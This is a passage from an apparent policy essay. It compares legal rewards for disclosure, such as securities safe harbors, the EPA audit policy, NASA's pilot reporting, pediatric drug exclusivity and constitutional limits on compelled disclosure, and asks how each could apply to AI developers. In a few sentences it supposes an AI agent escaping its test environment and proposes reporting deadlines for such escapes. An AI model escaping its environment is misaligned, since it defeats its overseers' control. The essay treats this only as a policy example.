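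Iowa's 2023 law adds a test that is easier to apply. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company must spend at least as much on its security program as the maximum probable loss it most recently calculated. But a company can spend the money badly, and a low estimate reduces the amount it has to spend. A retailer that calculates a maximum loss of $200,000 from a breach can qualify with a much smaller program than a competitor that honestly estimates $2 million, unless someone successfully challenges the calculation.

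### Forecasts with warnings attached

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that publish forecasts. Before the Act, fear of being sued over inaccurate forecasts discouraged companies from making them. Suppose a drug company predicts sales of $500 million, but a clinical trial fails and sales reach only $100 million. Its share price collapses and investors sue. Under the Act, the company isn't liable if it identified the prediction as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ.

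Congress wanted companies to give specific warnings, and a conference report on the bill explained that boilerplate would not be enough. A warning that "clinical trials sometimes fail" is of very little use to investors because it applies to every drug company. A warning that half of the forecast depends on one drug, whose last trial gave mixed results, is much more useful. Courts have refused protection to companies whose warnings were cursory, too cryptic for an average investor, or not updated when the risks changed.

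Under the Act, courts also let a company refer to warnings in its official filings instead of repeating them with each forecast. The warnings don't have to mention the particular risk that later made the forecast wrong. At least one appeals court has read the Act to protect a forecast with good enough warnings even if executives didn't believe the forecast.

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies. After the Act passed, significantly more companies issued forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, so companies didn't seem to use their new protection to make wilder predictions.

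The increase in forecasts was greatest at the companies most likely to be sued, as one would expect if the Act caused it, although technology companies might have published more forecasts anyway during the boom of the late 1990s. But Richard Rosen, a lawyer who assessed the Act after two and a half years, wrote that it had "wholly failed" to produce more forecasts, and argued that it mostly repeated protections judges had already developed. Both accounts could be partly right if the Act increased forecasts measurably but by much less than Congress had hoped.

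### A reward and then a mandate

From 1996 to 2005, most companies could choose whether to describe their risks in their annual reports, and the safe harbor gave them a reason to do so. In December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made these warnings mandatory for most public companies, and the safe harbor remained in place. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, used the change to compare the two rules. (A journal published the final version in 2016.)

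Nelson and Pritchard first estimated each company's chance of facing a securities class action in a given year, based mainly on its size, share price and trading volume. The average chance was about 2% across all companies and 13% in the riskiest tenth. They then randomly chose 181 companies that had been in the riskiest tenth at least once before the mandate and 112 that had never ranked above the sixth decile of risk, and compared the two groups' annual reports from 1996 to 2010.

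The study counted the words in each company's warnings and measured how hard they were to read. To detect copying, it checked how many three-word sequences matched the previous year's warnings. It also tested whether longer warnings predicted a more volatile share price over the following year, which would suggest that the warnings contained real information about risk.

| | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
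|---|---|---|
| Length | Low-risk companies' median never exceeded 600 words, while high-risk companies' rose steadily | Low-risk companies wrote much more, but typically less than half as much as high-risk ones |
| Length relative to management's discussion of results | About 50% at high-risk companies from 2000, about 10% at low-risk ones | Similar in both groups |
| Copying | High-risk companies copied less | No significant difference, leaving out 2005 |
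| Readability | High-risk companies' warnings were easier to read | No significant difference |
| Longer warnings predicted a more volatile share price | Only at high-risk companies | In both groups |

The safe harbor led companies that feared lawsuits to warn investors about their weaknesses. Their median warning grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, and the warnings were useful to investors even when they were voluntary. Companies at low risk of being sued mostly ignored the safe harbor, because protection from an unlikely lawsuit was not worth describing their weaknesses. They wrote substantial warnings only when the SEC required them, and those warnings were then informative too.

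The mandate didn't make companies write something new each year. Low-risk companies revised their warnings heavily in 2005 but soon went back to copying as much as before. Over the whole period, the typical overlap with the previous year's warnings was 61% for high-risk companies and 77% for low-risk ones. The warnings of two different companies typically had only about 1% in common.

Nelson and Pritchard selected high-risk companies by their exposure to lawsuits, but such companies might have had more dangers to describe. The study found only a weak correlation between a company's legal risk and the volatility of its shares, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. The mandate also gave the SEC a reason to review the warnings and ask companies about them, and the study can't separate the effect of that scrutiny from that of the rule itself.

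It also can't show that a mandate alone would have been enough, since companies kept their protection after 2005. High-risk companies still wrote more than the mandate seemed to require, and they added to their warnings when their legal risk rose but didn't shorten them when it fell. The reward and the mandate therefore seem to have worked together. A later study, summarized by HKUST (2022), a Hong Kong university, found that companies that didn't describe their risks until they had to then published more forward-looking statements. Once they had to write the warnings anyway, they could make predictions with less fear of a lawsuit.

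This is the most direct evidence available on whether to reward AI developers for disclosure or require it. It suggests that a liability shield alone would get useful documents from developers that expect to be sued and very little from the rest. A startup with few assets, or a company whose victims can't trace their injuries to its model, might disclose as little as the companies at low risk of being sued, even if its product is dangerous.

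The forecast safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits over the forecast itself, but investors can still sue it for lying about last year's sales. The RISE Act would instead protect a developer from lawsuits over injuries its product caused. Congress could follow the 1995 law more closely by protecting a developer's good-faith predictions about its model's risks, while letting patients such as Reyes sue over the carelessness that injured them.

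### Choosing the right conditions

In each of these cases, many firms took the steps the law listed. Websites removed material after receiving a notice, more hospitals bought encryption software, and companies that might be sued described their risks at length. The benefit to anyone else depended on how closely the listed step was connected to the harm.

Encryption, for example, protects against only some data breaches. Lost or stolen equipment accounted for 78% of the publicized medical breaches that Miller and Tucker examined, and encryption should protect those patients as long as the key isn't with the laptop. Fraud accounted for another 20%, and encryption does little to stop an employee who is allowed to open the files. States that withdrew the exception for encrypted data when a thief also had the key tied it more closely to preventing harm than states with a blanket exception. Also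 requiring firms to control which employees can see which records would have tied it more closely still.

A model card also gives only partial protection against dosing errors. A developer that wants immunity will publish the card, but this prevents an overdose only if a pharmacist reads and acts on it. A safe harbor could address the danger directly by requiring the developer to test its tool on patients with weak kidneys and withdraw it if more than one dose in 1,000 is seriously wrong. For this kind of product, legislators could ask hospitals and pharmacists which tests to require.

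The right list of procedures is much less obvious for a frontier model, because experts don't agree on which precautions would prevent a catastrophe. It would also differ between a medical product and a coding agent. *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) recommends that states combine a minimum set of widely recognized security practices with guidance for each sector, and legislators could do the same for AI.

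Lawmakers could instead use a general standard, as Congress did when it asked for "meaningful" warnings, and let courts reject documents that meet only the letter of the law. Such a standard is harder to satisfy with boilerplate. But a developer can't be sure in advance that its documents will qualify, so it will value the protection less and may decline the offer.

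## Legal rewards for reporting violations and producing test data

A government can also reward people for providing specific information rather than for following a procedure. The United States cuts penalties for companies that report their own pollution violations, spares pilots some punishments if they report their own mistakes, and delays generic competition for drug makers that test their products on children.

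### Polluters that report themselves

A factory that audits itself may produce evidence that can be used to prosecute it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) recounts how several companies in the 1990s had to pay significant fines after telling regulators about emissions they had discovered themselves. Some states responded by letting companies keep their environmental audits out of court, which protected the companies but gave the public no information. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) preferred to reward disclosure, and introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 to do so.

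An EPA fine generally has two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other is a "gravity" penalty based on how serious the violation was. Under the policy, a company that meets nine conditions pays no gravity penalty, but the agency can still recover the savings. Suppose a plant saved $200,000 by installing a filter late and would normally owe a gravity penalty of $300,000. If it reports itself and meets the conditions, it pays at most $200,000.

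The EPA requires the company to find the violation through an audit or a compliance system, not through legally required monitoring. After discovering it, the company must report it in writing within 21 days and usually fix it within 60. The report must come before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway. The company must also cooperate and prevent a recurrence. The policy excludes repeat violations and any that caused serious harm or broke an existing order. A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions still gets a 75% cut.

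Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. The EPA refused relief fewer than a dozen times because of serious harm or imminent danger. In fiscal 2025, it received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. It concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases of its own that year (EPA, 2026).

### Why companies mostly report paperwork

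These totals are a poor measure of how much pollution the policy uncovers. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies reported from 1994 to 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but 17% of the others. The average fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 for a self-reported violation and $17,800 for one in the agency's ordinary administrative cases.

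Many of the early disclosures came from the telephone company GTE. It had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites, and the EPA counted 511 violations. Emergency crews need to know where the acid is, but none of it had spilled.

The structure of the fine may explain this pattern. A company that reports a violation pays F(1 − x), where F is the total fine and x is the gravity share. A company that stays silent expects to pay pF, where p is the chance that the EPA finds the violation by itself. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if p is greater than 1 − x.

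GTE had saved just $52,264 by not filing the notices, and its gravity penalty would have been $2.38 million, so reporting made sense if it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 2%. A plant that saved $2 million by not buying pollution equipment and faces a gravity penalty of $500,000 would do better to stay silent unless it thinks the chance is above 80%. Making violators give up their savings preserves deterrence, as the theory of self-reporting recommends, but it makes the offer least attractive for the violations that regulators most want to hear about.

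Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly because the EPA rarely recorded the two parts of a fine separately. They also suggest that missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than a leak, and that admitting to emissions may invite private lawsuits. Some companies may have reported small violations to distract inspectors from large ones. Each explanation would call for a different change to the policy.

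### Inspectors and later performance

Every company can claim the reward, but it seems to work mainly on those that already expect trouble from regulators. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) summarize their separate finding that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for extra scrutiny.

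*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. But regulators had probably inspected many of the companies they caught, so this comparison could hide the effect of inspections. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico, the study found that companies mostly use the policy to report violations. It also found that large companies use it more than small ones.

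Companies' behavior after disclosing is more encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) matched 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with more than 19,000 others in the same industries and with the same recent history of inspections and violations. The number of abnormal toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, fell by 20% at the disclosing facilities relative to the others. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities 17% less often.

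Releases fell by 23% at facilities that already had clean records, but those with recent violations showed no clear improvement, and regulators did not noticeably relax their scrutiny of them. Excusing every discloser from inspections would therefore be a mistake.

The 2007 draft and its published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also found that companies that disclosed violations had better compliance records afterwards. This is weaker evidence than the fall in releases, because an inspector who appreciates a company's honesty may cite it for less. The release figures don't depend on inspectors' goodwill, though companies report them themselves. A company that had just decided to take pollution seriously might also disclose more and spill less even without the policy.

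If companies report their violations because they fear inspectors, the EPA may receive fewer reports when it enforces less aggressively. In December 2025, the agency's acting enforcement chief told staff in a memo to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement (Fish and Walkley, 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). The fiscal 2025 figures predate that memo.

### An audit policy for AI developers

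The disclosures are usable partly because each concerns a specific violation that the company has to fix. Even if no official reads the report carefully, the public still benefits when the company repairs a tank or provides a missing notice. This matters because the EPA's inspector general found that the agency could not ensure that it screened disclosures effectively for crimes and imminent hazards (EPA OIG, 2022).

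*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting good-faith safety research and auditing with safe harbors that don't create a "liability gap". In November 2026, the White House proposed limiting regulatory liability for AI companies that report incidents, which is closer to the EPA's program. To match that program, the proposal would need a reporting deadline, a duty to fix the fault, and a rule that denies relief if outside researchers were about to expose the incident. For example, a developer whose agent escaped a test environment might have 21 days to report the escape and 60 days to repair the environment.

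Developers would also need some reason to fear discovery. They face nothing like the EPA's inspections of factories, and an agent's escape may leave no trace outside the company's own logs. The Illinois audits due to begin in 2028 could make discovery somewhat more likely.

The EPA's experience also suggests that a reporting program for AI developers could mostly receive reports of late forms and missing signatures. A regulator should count serious faults separately from paperwork faults and publish both numbers. It could also guarantee that it won't penalize a developer more for a fault the developer reports than for the same fault found by someone else. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a related rule that would lower fines for companies whose own investigations helped the regulator catch them, even if they had not volunteered the results. An AI developer would then have less reason to avoid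 testing its model.

### Pilots who report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning TWA's (NASA, 2026).

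The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, started a reporting program in 1975. Since April 1976 NASA has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA employs aviation researchers but can't fine a pilot or suspend a license, so pilots have less reason to fear it. The FAA funds the system and grants the legal protection.

Suppose a pilot accidentally flies into restricted airspace and sends NASA a report within 10 days. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can put the violation on her record but will not fine her or suspend her license. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. It also doesn't apply if the FAA has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, though she can file any number of reports.

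Two analysts screen each report, and one may call the pilot to clarify what happened. NASA then removes identifying details and returns the strip of the form with her name on it, which serves as proof of filing. It destroys the original. The FAA's own rules also forbid it to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026, it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had sent over 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

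Some of the fixes are small. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that marked a closed area, because crews might miss it in bad weather. The same year, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon in the Midwest, and arranged to correct them.

### Whether the reports make flying safer

NASA also gives the system some credit for larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight. But it admits that the number of accidents the system has prevented is "unknowable". Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national program to evaluate the system's overall effectiveness. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft,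 training and air traffic control have also improved.

The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because they are voluntary and, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns, NASA doesn't verify them. Annual reports fell about 40%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't mean that each flight became safer. The best evidence for the system is the list of hazards that someone corrected after an alert. It shows that people use the information, but not how many lives this has saved.

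The aviation reports are usable because former pilots, controllers and mechanics read them, sort them with standard codes and know whom to call. Anyone can search the database, and people have done so more than 420,000 times since 2006. An AI version that only collected accounts of strange model behavior would lack most of what makes the aviation system valuable.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports of AI incidents. The aviation system is a good model for the voluntary part, but its reward, a promise not to suspend the reporter's license, would not help AI engineers, who have no license. They would need protection from dismissal and from claims that they broke a confidentiality agreement. The California and Illinois laws against retaliation provide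 some of this protection, but only for warnings about catastrophic dangers.

Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain. A report of a confusing sign at a busy airport could have come from any of hundreds of crews, but a detailed account of an agent escaping from an unusual test environment could identify the company and perhaps the team. The organization receiving such a report might have to withhold it from the public until it had several similar ones, or warn the other developers privately. The organization would still need to be separate from any agency that punishes developers, or engineers would have the same doubts about it that pilots would have had about the FAA.

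### Six more months without generic competition

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects what people already know, but a government may also want information that doesn't exist yet. For decades, drug companies rarely tested medicines on children, so physicians had to guess the dose from studies of adults. Since 1997, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to offer companies six extra months of protection from generic competition if they run pediatric trials at its request.

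The FDA sends a written request that specifies the studies, the ages of the children and the deadline. The company may decline, but if it submits studies that fairly meet the request, it gets six more months of exclusivity even if the drug is useless or harmful in children. A company therefore has no financial reason to hide a bad result from the FDA. Under an AI certification scheme, by contrast, a developer that reveals a bad test result may lose its protection.

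Pediatric exclusivity has produced information that physicians can act on. For instance, trials showed that young children need a higher dose of the epilepsy drug gabapentin for their weight than older children do. But the extra protection also covers the drug's sales to adults, so its value is almost unrelated to the cost of the trials or the number of children who take the drug.

Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated the costs and returns for nine drugs in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (2007). The median cost of the trials was $12.3 million, and the median net return from the six months of exclusivity was $134.3 million. Net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. Li and colleagues concluded that the program overcompensates best-selling drugs, while other drugs have more modest returns.

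### How a fixed reward overpays

Suppose a drug sells $800 million a year, its trials cost $12.3 million (the median Li found), and generic competitors would take three quarters of its sales. Keeping them out for six months preserves $300 million of the company's $400 million in sales over that period. After $75 million in production and other costs, and tax at 30%, the company gains $157.5 million, almost 13 times what it spent on the trials.

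Each extra week is worth about $6 million to this company, so just over two weeks would have paid for the trials. Patients and insurers pay brand-name prices for the other 24 weeks without getting any more information.

A drug with sales of $40 million a year would earn one twentieth as much, or about $7.9 million. Its maker would lose money on the same trials and should decline to run them, even if thousands of children take the drug. On these assumptions, a company breaks even at annual sales of roughly $62 million. The reward is worth nothing for a drug that already has generic competitors, and in 2002 Congress authorized public funding to test such drugs.

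More recent returns are also high. Michael Sinha and colleagues (2018) studied drugs that earned the extension from 2007 to 2012 and found a median trial cost of $36.4 million and a median net return of $176 million.

Supporters can reply that the reward should be compared with the benefit to children rather than the cost of the trials. Knowing the right dose may be worth $157.5 million if it spares enough children from serious harm, and companies had produced little of this information without a reward. That argument could justify the program as a whole, but not paying the maker of a best-selling drug far more than it would have accepted. Congress could vary the extension with the drug's sales, or reimburse the trials at, say, twice their cost. Under the second option, the maker of the $800 million drug would receive $24.6 million instead of $157.5 million, though officials would have to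 check that companies didn't inflate their bills.

A liability shield for AI would have the same defect. If one dosing tool serves 2,000 hospitals and another serves 20, the shield might be worth a hundred times as much to the first developer, though testing either tool on patients with weak kidneys would cost about the same. The defect would also be harder to correct than it is for drugs, whose sales can be measured, because no one can count the lawsuits a developer avoided. Insurance premiums might give a rough estimate.

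### Publication and the 2003 mandate

For the first few years, companies could earn the exclusivity without publishing their results. *Peer-Reviewed Publication of Clinical Trials Completed for Pediatric Exclusivity* (2006), by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, found that only 113 of the 253 studies submitted from 1998 to 2004, or 45%, had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Companies were more likely to publish trials of whether a drug worked, and trials that led to a favorable change in its label, so a physician who relied on journals would have gotten an overly positive picture of the drugs.

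Congress had already begun to address this. A 2002 law required the FDA to publish summaries of its reviews of the pediatric studies. A 2007 law required it to publish the full medical, statistical and pharmacology reviews, generally within 210 days of the company's submission. The 2007 law also required drug labels to describe the results even when a trial failed or was inconclusive. These rules made the FDA responsible for publication, so the release of results no longer depended on the company's willingness to publish or a journal's interest in negative results.

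The voluntary offer also left gaps in pediatric testing where trials were not profitable. The FDA issued a rule requiring such testing in 1998, but a federal court struck it down in 2002 because Congress had not given the agency that power. Congress did so the next year with the Pediatric Research Equity Act. The act generally requires companies seeking approval for a new drug, or for a new use or form of an existing one, to study it in children unless the FDA waives or defers the requirement.

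The mandate generally covers only the use for which the company seeks approval. If a company wants to sell a drug for arthritis, the FDA can require tests on children with arthritis but can't use the Act to make it study a childhood skin disease that the drug might also treat. The FDA can still request that study in return for exclusivity. The RACE for Children Act of 2017, which took effect in August 2020, makes an exception for cancer drugs. If a new drug for an adult cancer acts on a molecular target that is relevant to a childhood cancer, the FDA must generally require a pediatric study, even if the adult cancer doesn't occur in children. A company can sometimes earn the six months partly with tests that the mandate already required.

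An AI version could divide the work similarly. A health regulator would require developers to test a dosing tool on the kinds of patients they market it for, and offer a reward for tests on other patients who might benefit. The regulator would write the test plan, much as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected. The regulator would also publish the results, including the error rate of any tool that failed.

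## Constitutional limits and enforcement of the condition

Many AI developers would prefer to keep their training data and test results private, as drug companies often would with the trial data that the FDA publishes. The US Constitution limits the government's power to demand such information. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and the First Amendment restricts its power to make people speak. Both amendments leave the government more room to offer a legal privilege in exchange for disclosure than to require disclosure outright.

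### Trade secrets as the price of a benefit

Before selling a pesticide, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency, which requires submitting test data. Monsanto objected when Congress let the agency publish such data and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that publishing it destroys the property because its value lies in competitors not having it. Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on what protection the law provided when the company submitted each set of data.

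From October 1978, the pesticide law let the agency disclose much of the health and safety data it received. Monsanto knew this when it submitted data, so disclosure would not be a taking. Between 1972 and 1978, the law had guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so the government would have to pay compensation if it disclosed them. For data submitted before 1972, when the law did not address disclosure, the majority found no taking. Justice O'Connor disagreed about public disclosure of this earlier data, because a criminal statute already forbade officials to reveal trade secrets.

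The Court's general rule favors trades. The government does not take a company's property when the company knows the conditions and voluntarily submits its data for the economic advantages of registration, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. But Monsanto's choice was voluntary only in that it could have stopped seeking registrations, and later cases limit when a government can rely on that kind of choice.

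Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this "could" further public health. In *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the companies. They could have avoided the law by leaving the Massachusetts market, but Judge Torruella's lead opinion reasoned that permission to sell a legal product is not a valuable government benefit. Monsanto had received more than that, including a period of exclusive use for some of its data. Torruella also noted that tobacco companies already complied with a Texas law that kept their lists confidential and a Minnesota law that made public only the use of certain substances, such as arsenic and lead. According to Holland & Knight (2004), the three judges split three ways, so the lead opinion is a weaker precedent than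 a majority opinion would be.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a requirement that raisin growers give the government 47% of their crop one year and 30% the next. The Court held that this was a taking, and that the government could not justify it as a condition of selling raisins across state lines. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege* quotes the Court's explanation that selling produce is not "a special governmental benefit that the Government may hold hostage". The Court distinguished selling produce from holding a permit to sell hazardous chemicals, so *Horne* did not overrule *Monsanto*. Because *Horne* involved a physical crop, its effect on demands for information is less certain.

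### A liability shield and a training exemption

A liability shield should survive all three decisions. A developer that declines the RISE Act's terms can still sell its dosing tool and faces the same lawsuits as before. Immunity from those lawsuits is a benefit the developer would not otherwise have. The documents it must publish in exchange for immunity describe the product the immunity covers, so the condition is related to the benefit.

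A disclosure rule that applied to every AI product on the market would look more like the Massachusetts law. The government could reply that frontier models are dangerous in the way pesticides are, but pesticide sellers need a registration to market their products, while most AI developers need no one's permission to market theirs. That argument would be stronger for a medical AI tool that already requires FDA approval.

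A copyright exemption for training is harder to assess, because it depends on whether training is already legal. If the courts decide that training infringes copyright, an exemption would give developers a permission they lack, and Congress could require a list of their training data in return. If training is fair use, a law that allowed it only for developers that disclosed their data would restrict something they can already do and make disclosure the condition for doing it, much as the raisin program did. Congress wrote fair use into the copyright statute and could narrow it, but the Supreme Court has described fair use as one of copyright's built-in protections for free speech, so there may be limits on how far Congress can go.

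The exchange must also offer developers a benefit they can refuse. US law requires publishers to deposit copies of their books with the government, which defended the rule as an exchange for copyright. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected that argument because authors receive copyright automatically when they write a work, so the publisher got nothing extra for its books. According to inversecondemnation (2023), a legal blog, the court added that the exchange might have been voluntary if owners had a simple and transparent way to give up copyright. An AI exemption would therefore be safer if developers had to apply for it, and could withdraw, than if every developer received it automatically and then owed the government documents.

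### Compelled speech and xAI's challenge

Courts are most lenient when a government requires a business to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. Other rules on commercial speech generally face intermediate scrutiny, so the government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to rules that compel other kinds of speech. The government then needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and it often loses.

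xAI sued California on December 29, 2025 over AB 2013, the law that requires a public summary of training data. It posted a short summary the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but argued that the law might require more. It claims that California is compelling it to speak, taking its trade secrets and enforcing a law too vague to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

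On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he thought datasets might be trade secrets, but that xAI had written about AI companies in general without showing that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. He also found the vagueness claim premature and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset", which it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

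The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. MLex (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

xAI appealed, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. xAI contends that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to reveal. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The duty to publish remains in force,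 and the appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

The same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws nine days before the hearing. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report the emissions of suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court applied strict scrutiny to both blocked requirements. Companies would often have had to estimate other firms' emissions, and the risk reports required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

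AB 2013 mostly requires facts about a developer's own data, so it resembles the part of the climate laws that survived. A startup that has to describe the data behind someone else's model has a stronger objection. The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires may also be more vulnerable, since a developer has to assess catastrophes that haven't happened. But a developer's tests of its own model are much closer to facts about a product than a forecast of future climate legislation is.

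The climate ruling also contains the best constitutional argument for trades. The court held that California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead of requiring the risk reports. If judges extend that reasoning to AI, a legislature might be unable to require disclosure and have to offer developers something in exchange for it. The ruling is preliminary, though, and doesn't bind courts outside the Ninth Circuit's western states and territories.

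### When an offer stops being optional

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government can't always attach whatever terms it likes to a benefit, even one it could refuse to give. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the program. By the same reasoning, Congress could ask a developer for a dosing tool's error rates in return for immunity covering that tool, but it could not ask the developer to endorse the government's views on AI.

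A trade also stops being optional if a developer can't realistically stay in business without it. Suppose a state made developers strictly liable for all injuries, then exempted those that published their safety tests. A court would probably accept this, because legislatures can generally change liability rules for future accidents. But if no insurer would cover a developer without the exemption, the developer would have to publish or leave the state, as the tobacco companies did. No precedent establishes how much pressure amounts to compulsion. The state could defend the trade more easily if some developers had declined it and kept selling.

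Letting developers choose also helps with older models. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it became law. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen a claim that the state is taking trade secrets. A developer that accepts a trade knows the terms before it discloses anything about those models.

### What an omission costs

A constitutional offer still needs a penalty for developers that break its terms. Suppose the developer of the dosing tool knows about the tenfold errors for patients with weak kidneys but omits them from the model card it provides in exchange for immunity from negligence suits. The errors then injure ten patients. Six of their pharmacists had read the card and would have checked the dose if it had mentioned the errors, while the other four never read it. A different fault, which the card describes accurately, injures 15 more patients.

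Each of the 25 patients loses $2 million. The developer was careless about both faults, so without immunity it would owe $50 million. The hospitals also paid $3 million for the tool and would want their money back if they learned that the card was misleading. (Assume that the immunity has no separate exception for recklessness.)

| Consequence of the omission | Developer pays | Average cost at a 20% chance of discovery | Who must discover it |
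|---|---|---|---|
| Loses immunity from the start | $50 million | $10 million | Any of the 25 patients |
| Loses immunity only for harm the omission caused | $12 million | $2.4 million | The six patients whose pharmacists read the card |
| Pays a fine of $1 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | A regulator, perhaps with a whistleblower's help |
| Is liable for a false statement | $15 million | $3 million | The same six patients and the hospitals |

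If disclosing the fault would have cost the developer $4 million in sales, only the first rule makes disclosing it cheaper than omitting it. The second rule would too if the chance of discovery were above one in three. A fine would have to exceed $20 million to have the same effect, but a regulator can collect one before anyone is hurt. AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

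The RISE Act uses the second rule for late updates and leaves each patient to prove that a warning would have changed her pharmacist's decision. Legislators could instead make the developer prove that the pharmacist would have ignored the warning. The four patients whose pharmacists never read the card might still lose, but without such proof the developer could owe up to $20 million.

Liability for false statements usually requires proof that the developer knew the card was misleading or was at least careless about its accuracy. A plaintiff can rarely prove knowledge without internal messages or an employee willing to testify. The False Claims Act rewards such employees, but it doesn't cover a private hospital's purchase unless a government program ends up paying for it.

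Revoking immunity back to the start gives every injured patient a reason to look for omissions. It also makes the developer pay $30 million for injuries unrelated to this one. Some developers would refuse the trade if a trivial mistake could have that effect.

In patent law, courts can refuse to enforce an entire patent if the applicant deliberately deceived the patent office about something important. Defendants made this accusation so often that applicants began protecting themselves by giving examiners large numbers of documents of little relevance. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the federal court that hears patent appeals made the accusation harder to prove. A defendant now generally has to show that the office would have rejected a claim if it had known the truth, and that the applicant specifically intended to deceive it. A similar rule for AI would cancel a developer's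 immunity from the start only if the developer knowingly hid a serious fault. After an honest mistake, the developer would lose immunity only for the resulting harm.

### Redactions and evidence

The developer could also describe the kidney fault in its card and then redact the description as a trade secret. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj notes that such provisions reduce the risk of a takings claim but may undercut transparency. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no comparable protection, which contributed to its defeat.

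An auditor can catch a bad redaction before a patient sues, but may depend on the developer for work. A regulator is more independent, though it would need enough staff to read the documents.

US chemicals law shows how a regulator can manage this. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most requests to keep information confidential, and the EPA must review at least a quarter of those requests, as well as most requests to hide a chemical's identity. Confidentiality generally lapses after ten years unless the company justifies it again. Most health and safety studies don't qualify for confidentiality. For AI, a similar rule would let a developer hide how it trained a dosing tool but not how often the tool failed.

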